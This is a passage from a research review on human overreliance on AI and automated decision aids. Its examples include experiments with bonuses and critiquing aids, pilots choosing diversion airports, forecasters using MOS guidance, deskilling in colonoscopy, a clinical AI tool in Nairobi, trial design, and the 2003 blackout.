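| Accepted AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| The same, where AI outperforms people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accuracy, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, where people outperform AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every picture was easy to exploit. Many participants collected it by choosing to solve a picture themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just given. The fall from 51% to 13% therefore overstates how much more participants thought for themselves.

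The targeted bonus worked better, particularly on pictures that people usually identify more accurately than the AI. But it also slowed people down and led them to reject more advice on pictures where the AI was more accurate. Multiplying accuracy by pictures completed gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes, fewer than the 16.3 for the group without a bonus.

Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant. But the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The evidence for the large fall in unaided acceptance is much stronger.

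A targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If a flood model made a wrong forecast about an unprecedented storm with high confidence, its operator would get no bonus for doubting it. Paying people for results avoids this problem and gives them no reason to pretend to work. In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent. Paying for results is harder in reservoir operation because a good decision can still end in a flood.

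### Practice with an aid that fails

People who are rewarded for checking a decision aid may still expect to find nothing wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried to change that expectation through training. They had 24 people manage a simulated technical process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and let some of them see the aid fail occasionally during training. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of them. The study was too small to estimate well how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent.

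Users of a reliable aid rarely see it make a mistake. Training in a simulator can show them in an afternoon as many failures as they would meet in years of work, but the practice failures need to resemble the real ones. An operator who has practised with frozen gauges will look for frozen gauges, and may not question a forecast from an outdated flood model when the gauges are working. Seeing failures can also make people reject an aid that is more accurate than they are, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with statistical forecasts.

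### Criticism and evidence without a recommendation

Unlike the aids discussed so far, which give the user an answer, a critiquing aid waits for the user to make a plan and then points out possible mistakes. *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (Guerlain et al., 1999) tested one with hospital laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood before a transfusion. The software followed their work and interrupted if, for example, they ruled out an antibody without enough evidence. Staff who received this criticism made fewer wrong identifications than staff who did not.

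That comparison shows that criticism can help, but not that it causes less overreliance than a recommendation would. There is good reason to expect that it does, because a user who has already worked out a plan can check a wrong criticism against it. The danger comes when the software fails to criticize a flawed plan. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, people seemed to take the absence of an alert as a sign that they had made no error, and they could take the absence of criticism the same way.

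Other aids supply evidence without judging the user's plan. Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that AI should help people weigh several hypotheses instead of recommending one, an approach he calls evaluative AI. At a reservoir, such an aid might show which readings are evidence for a flood and which are evidence against it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) describes a similar medical tool. It directs pathologists to parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, but does not show whether it classifies them as cancer. Its designers set it to flag too many places rather than too few, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in any of them can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

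Bansal's experiment included a partial test of this approach. When the AI's confidence was low, one version showed arguments for its two most likely answers instead of only the most likely one. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use separate pieces of information from an AI when treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They designed eight types of cue, including unusual features of a case and what other doctors had done. They interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they worked through difficult cases. Some cues led the doctors to consider alternatives, while others helped them resolve contradictions or settle on a plan. The doctors valued cues that added to what they already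 knew.

Sepsis resembles the reservoir in that treatment changes the patient's condition and so affects the next decision. Intravenous fluid raises dangerously low blood pressure, but too much can build up in the lungs. An aid that draws attention to fluid already given may help a doctor avoid the mistake of beer-game players who forgot what they had ordered. However, the study examined how cues shaped the doctors' reasoning, not how many wrong cues they followed. Some cues may also act as recommendations, such as telling a doctor that 90% of similar patients received a certain drug.

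### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang and colleagues (not the team that tested the weather models) compared hints directly with recommendations for pilots. They asked 32 professional pilots to choose another airport in three simulated emergencies. Every pilot had a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports, in one of four versions. The first only displayed information. The second also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third, called continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

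In one case, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking into account that other flights to Hamburg would also divert there and soon fill it. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
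| Information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Hanover was a good choice for one aircraft but a poor one for all of them, because an aid that gave every crew the same advice would have helped cause the congestion it had failed to predict. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, but this warning was not enough for most of those who received recommendations.

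The only significant difference was between the recommendations and the basic version. With eight pilots per group, the results do not establish that continuous support leads to less overreliance than recommendations. Highlighting also influenced decisions, so a hint can steer people towards a poor option even without a recommendation. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, and several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

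Continuous support had a clearer benefit for speed. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than pilots with the basic version. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked an airport in case something urgent happened, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their choice. Pilots without that preparation had to check the recommendation before deciding.

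Preparation helped pilots less when they had prepared for a different emergency. Most had planned for a situation that required a quick landing. After the Hamburg airport closed, they had plenty of time and needed an airport convenient for their passengers, so their plans were of little use.

### Showing what a forecast does not know

A decision aid for a chaotic system has to show uncertainty to avoid misleading users, who cannot look up next week's rainfall the way pilots can ask air traffic control about congestion at Hanover. Many designers worry that ordinary users will misunderstand probabilities or lose confidence in the forecast.

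*Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants managed a road company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the forecast temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only the temperature grew more reluctant to act on them than those who saw the probability. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but participants who received both the advice and the probability did best.

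The benefit of showing a probability is easiest to see when a precaution is cheap. Suppose a company responsible for salting roads faces a penalty for an icy road that is six times the cost of salt, so salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in six. On a night with a forecast low of 1°C and a 30% chance of freezing, someone who sees only the temperature might leave the roads alone, while someone who sees the probability can tell that the company should salt them. The person who sees the probability also has less reason to reject the forecast if the roads stay dry.

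An uncertainty display needs accurate numbers to be useful. Bansal's team had to correct its language models' confidence scores before showing them, because the original scores did not match how often the models were right. A correction based on past cases may fail in new conditions. In Buçinca's experiment, adding a confidence score to doubtful suggestions did not significantly change people's performance. Uncertainty can still be worth showing, but users need to know how to act on it, as the road managers could by comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

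The form of the display may also matter. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts for three tasks with factory data. The chatbot reduced mental workload and was faster on the simpler tasks, but these advantages shrank as tasks became more complex, and neither interface was consistently more accurate. The data did not change while people worked, however. In a developing flood, charts may have an advantage because they stay visible and can show a whole ensemble spreading over time, whereas a chatbot's user has to know what to ask.

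### Trying out actions

Besides a forecast, an operator needs to know how an action would change the outcome. A "what if" simulator lets the operator try different water releases before opening a gate. It would have helped the reservoir operator who forgot about the water already on its way, because the simulated level would have overshot the target before the real one did.

In one of the prototypes that Sivaraman and colleagues built for sepsis, a doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the predicted risk that the patient will need a further drug. The doctor chooses the plan but still needs to check the predictions, because any of them can be wrong.

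Predictions of an action's effects are particularly risky if the model has learned only from past decisions. Suppose dam operators have opened the gates fully only before major floods. In their records, fully open gates coincide with high water, so a model fitted to those records may predict that opening the gates will raise the reservoir. Its everyday forecasts could still be accurate, because it correctly predicts high water when operators prepare for a flood. But a user who simulated opening the gates with this model would get the effect backwards. A simulator that calculates the level from inflow and outflow avoids this mistake, although it can still be wrong about the inflow.

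Simulator practice also needs to teach people more than the answer to one scenario. Paich and Sterman's students improved over five simulated product launches, but mostly by remembering the size of the market. A better exercise would change the delays and limits between runs, so that remembering the last answer would not be enough.

### Warning that a case is unfamiliar

A simulator may not indicate when conditions fall outside those its model was built for. A separate warning could help, as long as it does not go off too often. The earlier example of 100 dam forecasts can help estimate how often is too often. It had 80 ordinary cases and 20 unusual ones, and following the aid every time gave 84 right decisions.

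Suppose the operator ignores the aid whenever a warning appears. Each unusual case that it catches raises the chance of a right decision from 40% to 70%. Each ordinary case that it wrongly flags lowers that chance from 95% to 75%. If the warning catches a share $h$ of unusual cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of ordinary ones, the expected number of right decisions is

$$84 + 6h - 16f.$$

A warning that catches 80% of the unusual cases and flags 10% of the ordinary ones gives 87.2 right decisions. If it flags 30% of the ordinary ones, the gain disappears. Ordinary weather is so much more common that even a modest rate of false warnings greatly reduces the number of right decisions.

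The example assumes that the operator judges unusual cases better than the aid does. If both misjudge the same cases, a warning that only hands over the decision would not help. It should instead prompt a step such as running a physics-based model or releasing some water early as a precaution. Like a critic that stays silent, a detector that misses an unusual case may falsely reassure the operator.

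### Power grids, railways and air traffic

Most of these experiments involved people judging separate cases, whereas controllers of electricity grids, railways and airspace manage networks in which one decision affects the next. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI assistants for all three, runs from October 2023 to 31 March 2027, according to AIoDP, an online platform for AI research. The grid assistant described in a presentation by AI4REALNET (2026) uses agents trained by trial and error in a simulated grid (reinforcement learning) and includes an alarm function. Such an alarm can warn operators in advance that the agent has little confidence in its next actions, which gives them time to take over.

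The project has prepared for tests with human operators. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a protocol with 12 scenarios and 62 measures, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The human side of the evaluation covers trust, workload, usability and collaboration. Measuring overreliance as well requires some scenarios with plausible but wrong recommendations. Researchers could then let a mistake develop for an hour in the simulated grid and see whether operators trace it to the recommendation they accepted or attribute it to something else, such as the weather.

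*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the simulator course that British trainee controllers take. Expert instructors assess AI agents by the standards they use for human trainees. This tests the AI's abilities more realistically than a simplified academic task does, and controllers already understand the standards. However, the course tests only the AI, not the controllers who might rely on it. A pass could encourage overreliance if controllers assumed that the AI would also handle unusual events as a qualified colleague would.

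### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It explicitly requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, and stop the system.

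The experiments suggest that awareness of a system's limits alone offers little protection against overreliance. Most of the pilots who received recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover even though they knew the software's limits, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still made worse diagnoses when the advice contained errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, which demands more than awareness, but it does not specify how many wrong recommendations users should be able to catch.

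The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that helps prevent a dam from overflowing is therefore more likely to fall under Article 14 than one that plans next month's water sales. Aviation and railway equipment come under separate EU laws. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

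*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), a proposal for AI software that carries out grid studies, cites the Act as a reason to have experts validate results in critical situations. Whether this prevents errors depends on how many results each expert has to approve and how easily they can check them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, because workload, missing information or a badly timed approval step can weaken it. A grid company could test its reviewers by adding studies with known errors to the ones they review and counting how many errors they catch.

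The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach in its guidance on clinical decision support. Under a 2016 law, some software for health professionals does not count as a medical device and so avoids the FDA's device rules. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This encourages companies to provide explanations, but professionals who can review a recommendation may not do so. In the maze experiment, participants who received written directions had everything they needed to check the AI's route, yet they accepted wrong answers about as often as participants who received no explanation.

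## Decision aids in working use

Most experiments on decision aids last a few hours, but a forecaster or a doctor may use the same aid every working day for years. In that time, users can learn its weaknesses, stop checking it, or lose the ability to work without it. Workplace evidence is harder to interpret because employers often introduce an aid along with other changes and rarely keep a comparison group without it. Weather offices have one of the longest records. Forecasters have used computer guidance since the late 1950s, and they can soon check against the actual weather whether they were right to follow it.

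### Guidance passed on unchanged

By the 1970s, American forecasters received weather maps from physics-based models, along with Model Output Statistics (MOS), a set of formulas that converted the models' output into forecasts for particular places. Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, reported in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that many forecasters came to work, accepted this guidance, put it into words and went home without using their own knowledge of meteorology. He called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading, and he expected a new computer system to make it easier to work this way.

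He put part of the blame on how offices treated mistakes. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually drew criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right. Under those conditions, even a forecaster whose departures are right nine times out of ten has a good reason to follow the guidance, whether or not they trust it.

Snellman had little evidence that forecasts were getting worse. The national centre's 30-hour forecast maps improved sharply after 1958, when computer guidance first arrived in time for forecasters to use it, but stopped improving after 1969. He thought this was probably partly because the guidance had stopped getting better and partly because forecasters were contributing less. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse for six years and then improved for two. He thought forecasters might have been relying too heavily on the guidance before the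 guidance itself improved, but wrote that he would need more information to be confident.

His figures for airports are more informative. From March to September 1976, seven of the region's offices compared their own 12- to 24-hour forecasts for 16 airports with those from MOS. When the cloud ceiling was below 1,000 feet, the forecasters had predicted it correctly 28% of the time and MOS 11%. For visibility below 3 miles, the figures were about a third and 13%. Low cloud and poor visibility matter greatly to pilots, yet the Weather Service's standard scoring system rated the two sets of forecasts about equal.

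The forecasters caught 28% of the low ceilings with access to the MOS guidance. They would have caught only 11% if they had passed the guidance on unchanged. But these percentages cover only the occasions when low ceilings occurred. A forecaster who predicts low ceilings more often will catch more of them and also give more false alarms, so a higher percentage does not by itself prove greater skill.

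### Weekly scores

Snellman's region began a programme in December 1975 to get forecasters to improve on the MOS guidance. Every week, headquarters sent each office a running score for its rain forecasts and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on the guidance. Comparing each office with the guidance for its own area made the ranking fairer, because rain is easier to forecast in a desert than on a wet coast.

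The programme used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the guidance gives a 50% chance of rain and a forecaster raises it to 70%. The guidance scores 0.25 either way, while the forecaster scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. On average, the forecaster scores 0.21 if the true chance is 70%, which is 16% better than the guidance, and 0.29 if the true chance is 50%, which is 16% worse. Good departures from the guidance therefore improved the score as much as bad ones worsened it, but supervisors had not been giving the two equal weight.

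The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking before the programme. In the programme's first winter it widened again, and for the later forecast periods it was larger than ever before. Snellman credits the renewed effort to competition and attention from management. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only one winter, and he gives no figures for a region without the programme. The San Francisco office ranked first, which he attributes partly to its film loops of satellite images, so its forecasters may have benefited from better information as well as stronger motivation. According to the memorandum's editorial note, the region was also using the results to promote the importance of human forecasters, so Snellman was not a neutral judge.

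Snellman opposed a plan under which people would forecast only the first few hours and leave the rest to the computer. He said a forecaster who accepts the computer's guidance until a critical situation arises is like an athlete who plays in important games without ever practising.

### Less time for analysis

*The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarises a January 2004 forum of the American Meteorological Society that offered a different explanation for heavy reliance. Since the late 1990s, Weather Service forecasters had increasingly started from model output in a gridded database, which software turned into maps and text. Some forecasters reported that making these products could take up more of their work than analysing the weather. By this explanation, forecasters may rely on the guidance because they have too little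 time to examine it.

One proposal at the forum was that forecasters should become managers who, like airline pilots, step in only at critical times. This is close to what Snellman had warned against. It depends on forecasters knowing when to intervene, but Stuart and colleagues note that they had a limited ability to recognise when they could improve on the models. Stuart and colleagues recommend prompt feedback and separate scores for dangerous or unusual weather, because average errors in temperature and rain forecasts probably hide what forecasters contribute. The article reports the views of people in the profession, many of whom had an interest in keeping a role for forecasters, and it does not measure how often forecasters followed bad guidance.

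### What Norwegian forecasters want from AI

Forecasters now face the same question about learned models, which score better on average than physics-based ones. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 50 forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo between April 2024 and June 2025. At the last two, the researchers asked forecasters what would make them trust AI forecasts as much as traditional ones.

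The forecasters wanted evidence that the AI models were at least as accurate as the traditional ones, based on tests against both observations and the traditional models. They also wanted to know what data the AI models had been trained on, whether those data included extreme events, and whether the forecasts were physically realistic. Scores alone would not be enough, so they asked for at least 6 to 12 months to use the two kinds of model side by side and see for themselves where the new ones went wrong.

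A year of parallel use would cover every season but might not include any record-breaking weather, where Zhang and colleagues found learned models weakest. The Norwegian forecasters also asked for case studies of rare and extreme events, which would partly make up for this.

The forecasters said their own experience on shift was their most important source of knowledge about a model. When they wrote down how well models predicted particular kinds of weather, they expressed confidence in their own judgement in 81% of the notes. Several of their opinions matched weaknesses the institute already knew about, such as forecasts that were too warm on the coldest winter nights. But each workshop had begun with a presentation of recent test results for the region, which may have influenced what they wrote.

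One forecaster wanted to "look up weather situations and how the models have previously performed" in them. Snellman had already suggested in 1977 that office computers should retrieve earlier weather patterns and up-to-date statistics on forecast errors. Such a tool would give forecasters a reason to doubt a particular forecast, which a good average score cannot do. The workshops recorded what forecasters said they needed, but not how they used AI guidance on a busy shift.

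### Colonoscopies without the AI

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise an automatic system would lose the skill to take over from it. One of the few direct tests in working use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors can use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

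| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same. The number of patients in whom the doctors found cancer changed little, from 6 before the introduction to 8 after it.

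The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list. If so, the doctors' total workload may have grown less than these figures suggest. But the patients may also have changed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of them.

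Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests that their habits may have changed instead, affecting their work when the AI was off. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen might search less carefully without one. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused. Data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel might have helped test this, but the study had none. A careless habit may be quick to correct, so the doctors might not need the retraining that a lost skill requires.

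Several of the researchers had received fees from Olympus, which makes the AI system, but the fees are unlikely to explain a result unfavourable to the product. Sánchez classifies the finding as a "signal", his term for a result that rests on a single study or on a design that allows other explanations.

### Later studies of the same skill

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

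| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results afterwards differed significantly from those at the start. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after the AI is removed. That would fit Osmani's idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits.

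The Norwegian result also does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points. The less experienced doctors gained practice throughout the trial, and their last-phase examinations took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Since the trial counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, it could not detect a reduced ability to find smaller ones.

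Two other studies found no harm either. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, although learning could again have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have produced the result. Given these studies, the Polish finding is a reason to measure unaided performance, but not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

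*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes that trainee surgeons should regularly work through cases and take assessments with the AI off. Unaided practice alone may not preserve skill. In the Polish study, detection fell after AI was introduced, even though nearly half of the subsequent examinations were unaided. Assessments would add feedback that ordinary unaided work may lack, but the paper presents no data on whether they preserve skill.

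Looking for polyps is also very different from controlling a nonlinear system. A polyp does not grow or shrink in response to the doctor's last movement, and a mistake with one patient does not change the condition of the next. The colonoscopy studies did not test the process-control skills that concerned Bainbridge, which could fade faster or more slowly than skill at finding polyps.

### An aid that interrupts only for likely errors

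The most favourable field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test there of AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model. The tool checks the patient's record in the background as the clinician works. A green signal means it has found no problem, a yellow one offers advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red one interrupts with a warning about a likely serious error. The clinician makes the decision in every case.

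The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with others who did not. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 20 in every 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 17 would have one with it.

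At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, so Penda had colleagues promote the tool and tracked how clinicians responded to it. Management in Snellman's programme also paid attention to what people did with the advice, but wanted them to improve on mediocre guidance, while Penda wanted staff to follow good warnings. The clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors, the opposite of deskilling. Only a test with the tool switched off could show whether they would keep the improvement.

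Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The physicians judged the care from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. PATH, a global health organisation, set up a randomised trial at Penda's clinics to measure the effect on patients more rigorously.

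The overall fall in errors does not measure how often clinicians followed a wrong warning or overlooked a problem because the signal was green. Clinicians might treat green as approval, much as people in the prescribing experiment treated a missing alert. Penda could measure this by comparing how often clinicians missed errors that the tool had also missed with how often clinicians without the tool missed the same kinds of error.

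### What users report about themselves

It is much easier to ask people about their use of AI than to check their work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs who used tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week. They described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work, and reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort this had taken, and how confident they had been in the AI and in themselves.

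Participants reported thinking critically on about 60% of these occasions. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also described spending less effort on gathering information and producing text, and more on checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work. This resembles the shift from doing work to supervising it that Bainbridge described in factories.

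The survey cannot establish that confidence in AI makes people think less. People may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, which needed little thought, or they may have remembered making little effort and inferred that they had trusted the tool. Each person also reported their confidence and effort at the same time, so a general tendency to answer positively or negatively could link the two. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change people's confidence in the AI and see whether their checking changed.

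The survey also cannot show whether people over-relied on AI, because the researchers did not know which of the AI's answers were wrong. People may be right to make little effort. Someone who accepted a wrong answer without noticing cannot report the mistake and may remember the occasion as a success. People can also describe good practice without following it, as the pilots in the false engine-fire experiment did. Surveys and workshops are more useful for finding out why people skip checks than for measuring how often this leads to an error. People may, for example, be short of time or face blame for disagreeing.

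### How repeated use changes what a study measures

Even a randomised trial can mislead if people change as they use an aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They recommend separately measuring several effects that most trials combine.

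Suppose a weather service tests an aid for deciding whether to issue flood warnings. After six months, it compares forecasters with different histories of using the aid.

| Forecasters' experience with the aid | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 70 |
| Use it today for the first time | 80 |
| Have had it for six months and still have it | 76 |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 64 |

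The immediate effect is the gain in performance when the aid is first used, 80 − 70 = 10. The habituation effect is the change with repeated use, 76 − 80 = −4, perhaps because the forecasters have stopped checking. The global effect is the sum of these two, 6, and measures the difference between always having the aid and never having had it. The skilling effect is the change in unaided performance after long use, 64 − 70 = −6, a loss of skill.

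A one-day trial of this aid would show a gain of 10 but miss the habituation. A six-month trial with separate groups would correctly show a gain of 6, but nobody would discover the loss of skill until the aid broke down. A trial that gave the same forecasters the aid on some days and not on others would be the most misleading. If they adapted as much as full-time users, it would compare 76 with 64 and show a gain of 12, twice the true figure, because the aid had made the forecasters worse on days without it.

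Budzyń and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in colonoscopy. In the months after the Polish centres introduced AI, the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of 2.9 percentage points. But both rates were below the 28.4% achieved without AI before its introduction. If exposure to AI caused the fall in unaided detection, some randomised trials have exaggerated its benefit by comparing it with doctors it had already made less careful. This argument is open to the same doubts as the fall itself, and the difference between 28.4% unaided and 25.3% with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment.

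To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing users at random into several groups. One group has the aid throughout, another never has it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. At any point, researchers can compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the aid, and people who have never had it. The Polish study lacked a comparison with people who had never had the aid, which would separate a loss of skill from ordinary changes over time. However, each group is smaller, so the estimates are less precise and the trial may need more people.

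The design assumes that one user's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the aid. This may not hold in a weather office, where forecasters discuss the models. Researchers might have to assign whole offices instead of individuals. The design also assumes that each outcome depends only on the decision made in that case, which is reasonable for separate patients but wrong for a reservoir. If an operator followed bad advice on Monday and released too much water, the level would still be too low on Thursday, even if the aid was off by then and Thursday's decision was sound. Researchers comparing individual days would wrongly attribute Thursday's low level to unaided judgement. For systems with delays and feedback, they would have to treat a whole season as one case, or let each operator manage a separate simulated reservoir from start to finish. Either would require far more time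 or far more operators than a trial with separate patients.

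## Investigations of accidents and failed forecasts

Accident investigators routinely follow one mistake through a system with delays and feedback, which experiments and trials rarely do. They use computer logs, recorded telephone calls and flight recorders. They can often show that a decision aid failed, but showing that people relied on it too much is harder. The evidence for overreliance is strong in the North American blackout of 2003 and mixed in the crash of Air France flight 447. It is weak in two well-known forecasting failures, Google Flu Trends and Zillow's house-buying programme.

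### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Shortly after four in the afternoon, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

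Two computer aids had failed earlier in the day. The first was alarm software that alerted operators at FirstEnergy, the power company where the trouble began, when a line disconnected or a reading passed a limit. The second was a state estimator at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy and many other networks. A state estimator uses readings and a mathematical model to calculate the voltages and flows throughout a network. Another program, called contingency analysis, then simulates the loss of individual lines and generators to check that the rest of the network could withstand it.

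The table follows the afternoon as reconstructed in the Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, of April 2004.

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | – | MISO's state estimator starts giving bad results |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check whether its network could survive another loss |
| 14:14 | – | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
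| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company phones, but FirstEnergy has seen no alarm |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rating | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | MISO phones FirstEnergy about an overload at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails at 93% of its emergency rating | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff at 15:42 that the screens are not updating |
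| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | – |

FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled while processing a single alarm. The rest of the system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to other companies, so an operator who searched the screens could have found the lost lines. Nothing prompted anyone to search, because the system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software. When the main server stopped at 14:41, the backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the main server at 15:08. They thought they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

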